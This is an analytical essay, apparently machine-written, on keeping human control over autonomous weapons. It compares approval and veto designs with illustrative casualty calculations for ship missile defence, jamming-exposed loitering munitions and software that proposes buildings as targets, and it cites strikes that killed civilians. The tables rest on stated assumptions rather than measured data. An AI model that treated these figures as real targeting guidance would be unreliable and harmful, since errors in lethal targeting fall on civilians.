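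This mixture fails if a crewed aircraft is classified as a missile, as happened to the British Tornado in 2003 and the first Super Hornet in 2024. The category for automatic fire therefore has to be narrower than "missile". An object flying just above the waves at 900 metres per second is very unlikely to have a pilot, but a fighter can fly at 300 metres per second. A programme could allow automatic fire at the faster object and require approval for the slower one, which also gives the crew more time to decide.

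Boulanin and colleagues caution that the ethical concerns can extend to people inside or near a targeted object. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without a link to any operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The drone may never have misidentified anything, so approval of the tanks before launch wouldn't necessarily have saved the civilians. An operator with a working link might have steered it away. A rule that permits automatic strikes on objects should therefore exclude strikes where people are likely to be near the target or along the weapon's route.

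### Limits tied to a map and a clock

Choosing settings in advance works on a ship because the ship is slow and has a captain aboard. In the Lieber Institute article, Carey argues that advance settings aren't enough for attack drones. A drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy territory in one flight, and setting it for the most sensitive of these areas gives up most of the benefit of autonomy. Changing its settings on the way requires a communications link, which the drone often lacks.

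Carey's remedy is the map of cells described earlier, in which each permission expires after a set period. Testers would rate each weapon on how reliably it performs a given task, such as attacking a particular class of target by itself. Commanders would classify each cell by risk. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably rated drone could choose its own targets. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other drone would need direct human control.

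Armies already have similar tools, including no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which are blocks of the map that commanders open to attack for set periods. Carey would assign each block a level of autonomy. Every boundary would have a recorded author, rating, time and expiry, so investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the block correctly and whether the weapon had deserved its rating.

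In terms of the calculation, Carey's map allows strikes by default only where wrong targets should be rare. Commanders therefore have to choose the area and period carefully. Suppose a cell is empty when the period begins, and a civilian vehicle enters once every five hours on average:

| Length of period | Chance that at least one civilian vehicle enters |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3% |
| 30 minutes | 10% |
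| 6 hours | 70% |

If traffic is spread evenly, doubling the area doubles the expected number of vehicles, just as doubling the time does. A commander should start with the shortest period in which the weapon can arrive and search, then shrink the area until the remaining risk is acceptable. A limit on the number of strikes reduces the harm if the traffic estimate is wrong. The table also assumes that the cell was empty at the start, which someone has to check shortly before launch.

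Mistakes about places do more harm when a commander marks the target area on a map. An operator who mistakes a house for a barracks may approve one wrongful strike, but a commander who marks an inhabited valley as empty exposes everyone in it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut two years ago. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." With such a weapon, the safety of anyone who doesn't belong on the battlefield depends almost entirely on who drew the boundary and what they knew.

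An enemy or a careless technician could also alter the map file. The Department of Defense directive calls for cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the possible consequences, so a map that switches human approval on and off should get strong protection.

Carey and Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagree about how much the records would help after something goes wrong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even after the strike, and that prosecutors are unlikely to convict a commander for deaths the commander didn't foresee. Carey's records would show who declared the cell empty and on what evidence, but not why a drone that destroyed itself selected a particular vehicle. A commander who can't expect to recover that information has another reason to keep the area small and the period short.

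Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome software that drafts the maps, as long as humans decide whether to adopt them. That moves the approval problem to an earlier stage, because a commander who accepts 400 coloured squares in a minute approves the map the way a hurried operator approves a target.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Aegis crews can rewrite their rules before every deployment, but only because the designers gave them that ability. A buyer who wants any of these mixtures should specify it in the contract.

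### Three weapons compared

The figures below apply the calculation to three weapons, each proposing 1,000 targets. They are based on the assumptions that an operator is ten percentage points more likely to let a wrong target through under a veto design than under an approval design, and that a weapon with the veto design keeps striking when the link fails.

| | Ship in a mass missile attack | Munition hunting launchers under jamming | Software proposing buildings |
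|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of an answer in time (s) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Missed strikes that a veto prevents | 796 | 630 | 18 |
| Wrongful strikes that a veto adds | 4 | 73 | 12 |
| Missed strikes prevented per wrongful strike | About 190 | About 9 | 1.5 |

#### A ship's missile defence

For the ship, the best choice is to fire by default at fast, low objects during an attack and to require approval for everything else. The time budget left the crew 13.6 seconds against the faster missile, and a large salvo would use that up. Few people would accept about 190 missed missiles to prevent one wrongful strike, because a missile that gets through could kill dozens of sailors.

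Returning aircraft can make approval the better choice again within minutes. Suppose only two missiles remain in the attack while 20 friendly jets come home, and the ship's equipment mislabels one jet in 20 as a missile. One of the three apparent missiles is then a friendly jet, and the crew may have time to judge each one individually. The captain should go back to approval before the jets come within range. Some of the Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so the change should depend on a positive count from the carrier. The captain should also go back to approval if a friend-or-foe system or data link fails, or if the threat is slow enough to examine.

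On a quiet patrol, nearly everything in the sky is harmless. If the ship's radar detects 10,000 aircraft during a deployment and the software mislabels one as a missile, that may be the only "missile" it reports. Near China, a mistaken launch could also start a conflict. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre he was comfortable sailing for months with no automatic rules active, provided he had tested them and could turn them on quickly, but the crew of Montgomery's fictional ship didn't have time to do that.

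Specific intelligence could justify firing by default even on patrol. If the ship is passing a known battery of supersonic missiles, the captain could limit default firing to objects coming from that direction at a speed and height no aircraft there could match. A radar aircraft overhead might give the crew enough warning to approve each shot instead.

#### A loitering munition under jamming

A munition that searches for rocket launchers should normally need human approval to attack a particular launcher. Once approved, it may finish that attack even if the communications link fails. Without approval, it should hold fire.

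In the table, a veto prevents 630 missed strikes here, but the link was down for nearly all of them, so nobody could have stopped them. If the link works for a third of the proposals and the operator answers nine in ten of those, a veto design that holds fire without a link would make only about 36 more strikes than approval, 30 right and six wrong. The real alternative to approval in heavy jamming is therefore a weapon with no human control.

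Whether that alternative is acceptable depends largely on what happens to the launchers that escape. If crews can find four out of five of them again before the launchers fire, nine missed strikes let fewer than two launchers escape for good. Most commanders would accept that to avoid hitting a bus. If the launcher is loading rockets aimed at a town and nobody will get another chance to strike it, a single missed strike might lead to more deaths than a wrongful one.

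Even then, the commander should allow unsupervised strikes only for a short period and in a small area that someone has recently checked for civilians and friendly troops. Mistaken strikes there would mostly hit wrecks and decoys, which wastes munitions but doesn't kill anyone. The commander should cancel the mission if refugees are reported on a nearby road, since nobody may be able to recall the weapon after launch. The commander should never allow unsupervised strikes when the target description covers people.

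Better equipment could make approval the better choice. If a fibre-optic cable or a sharper camera lets the operator recognise most launchers before losing contact, requiring approval causes few missed strikes, and there is little reason to allow unsupervised attack. If the operator can never recognise a launcher before the link fails, requiring approval means not using the weapon there, and the commander should consider another weapon first.

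#### A strike on a building

When software proposes a strike on a building, the operator should have to approve it. A building stays where it is, so the operator can nearly always answer in time, and a veto would prevent only 18 missed strikes in 1,000. It would also add about 12 wrongful strikes, mostly because operators judge less well under a veto. The veto is therefore better only if a wrongful strike is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a missed one. That is hard to argue for a building, which is usually still there the next day if the strike is missed.

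Approval alone still lets through about 29 wrongful strikes in this example, so the quality of the reviewer's judgement matters far more than the default. Adding a second reviewer who also passes 30 per cent of wrong targets, but makes independent mistakes, would reduce the number to about nine. If both reviewers rely on the same outdated file, the number could stay near 29. Outdated data reportedly led US forces to hit a school at Minab, and a second reviewer reading the same file might not have prevented the strike.

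When the target is a building, there is also time to ask the approver to write down what the building is used for now, what evidence shows this, when someone last observed it, who is likely to be inside, and why destroying it is worth the expected harm. If the approver can't answer one of these questions without copying the software's summary, the strike should wait.

If someone were firing rockets from the roof, the approver would have only minutes to review the request, and delay would be more dangerous. The approver would also have fresh evidence of how the building is being used, but not of who is sheltering on the floors below. This could justify a quicker approval, but not replacing approval with a veto, because whoever is watching the rockets can also answer the request.

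A veto would make sense only if an attack from the building left no time to wait for human approval and the commander had good reason to believe that no civilians were inside or nearby. Few buildings meet both conditions. A backlog of proposals doesn't count as a lack of time. If software proposes buildings faster than analysts can check them, the unchecked proposals should expire, and the commander can ask for more analysts.
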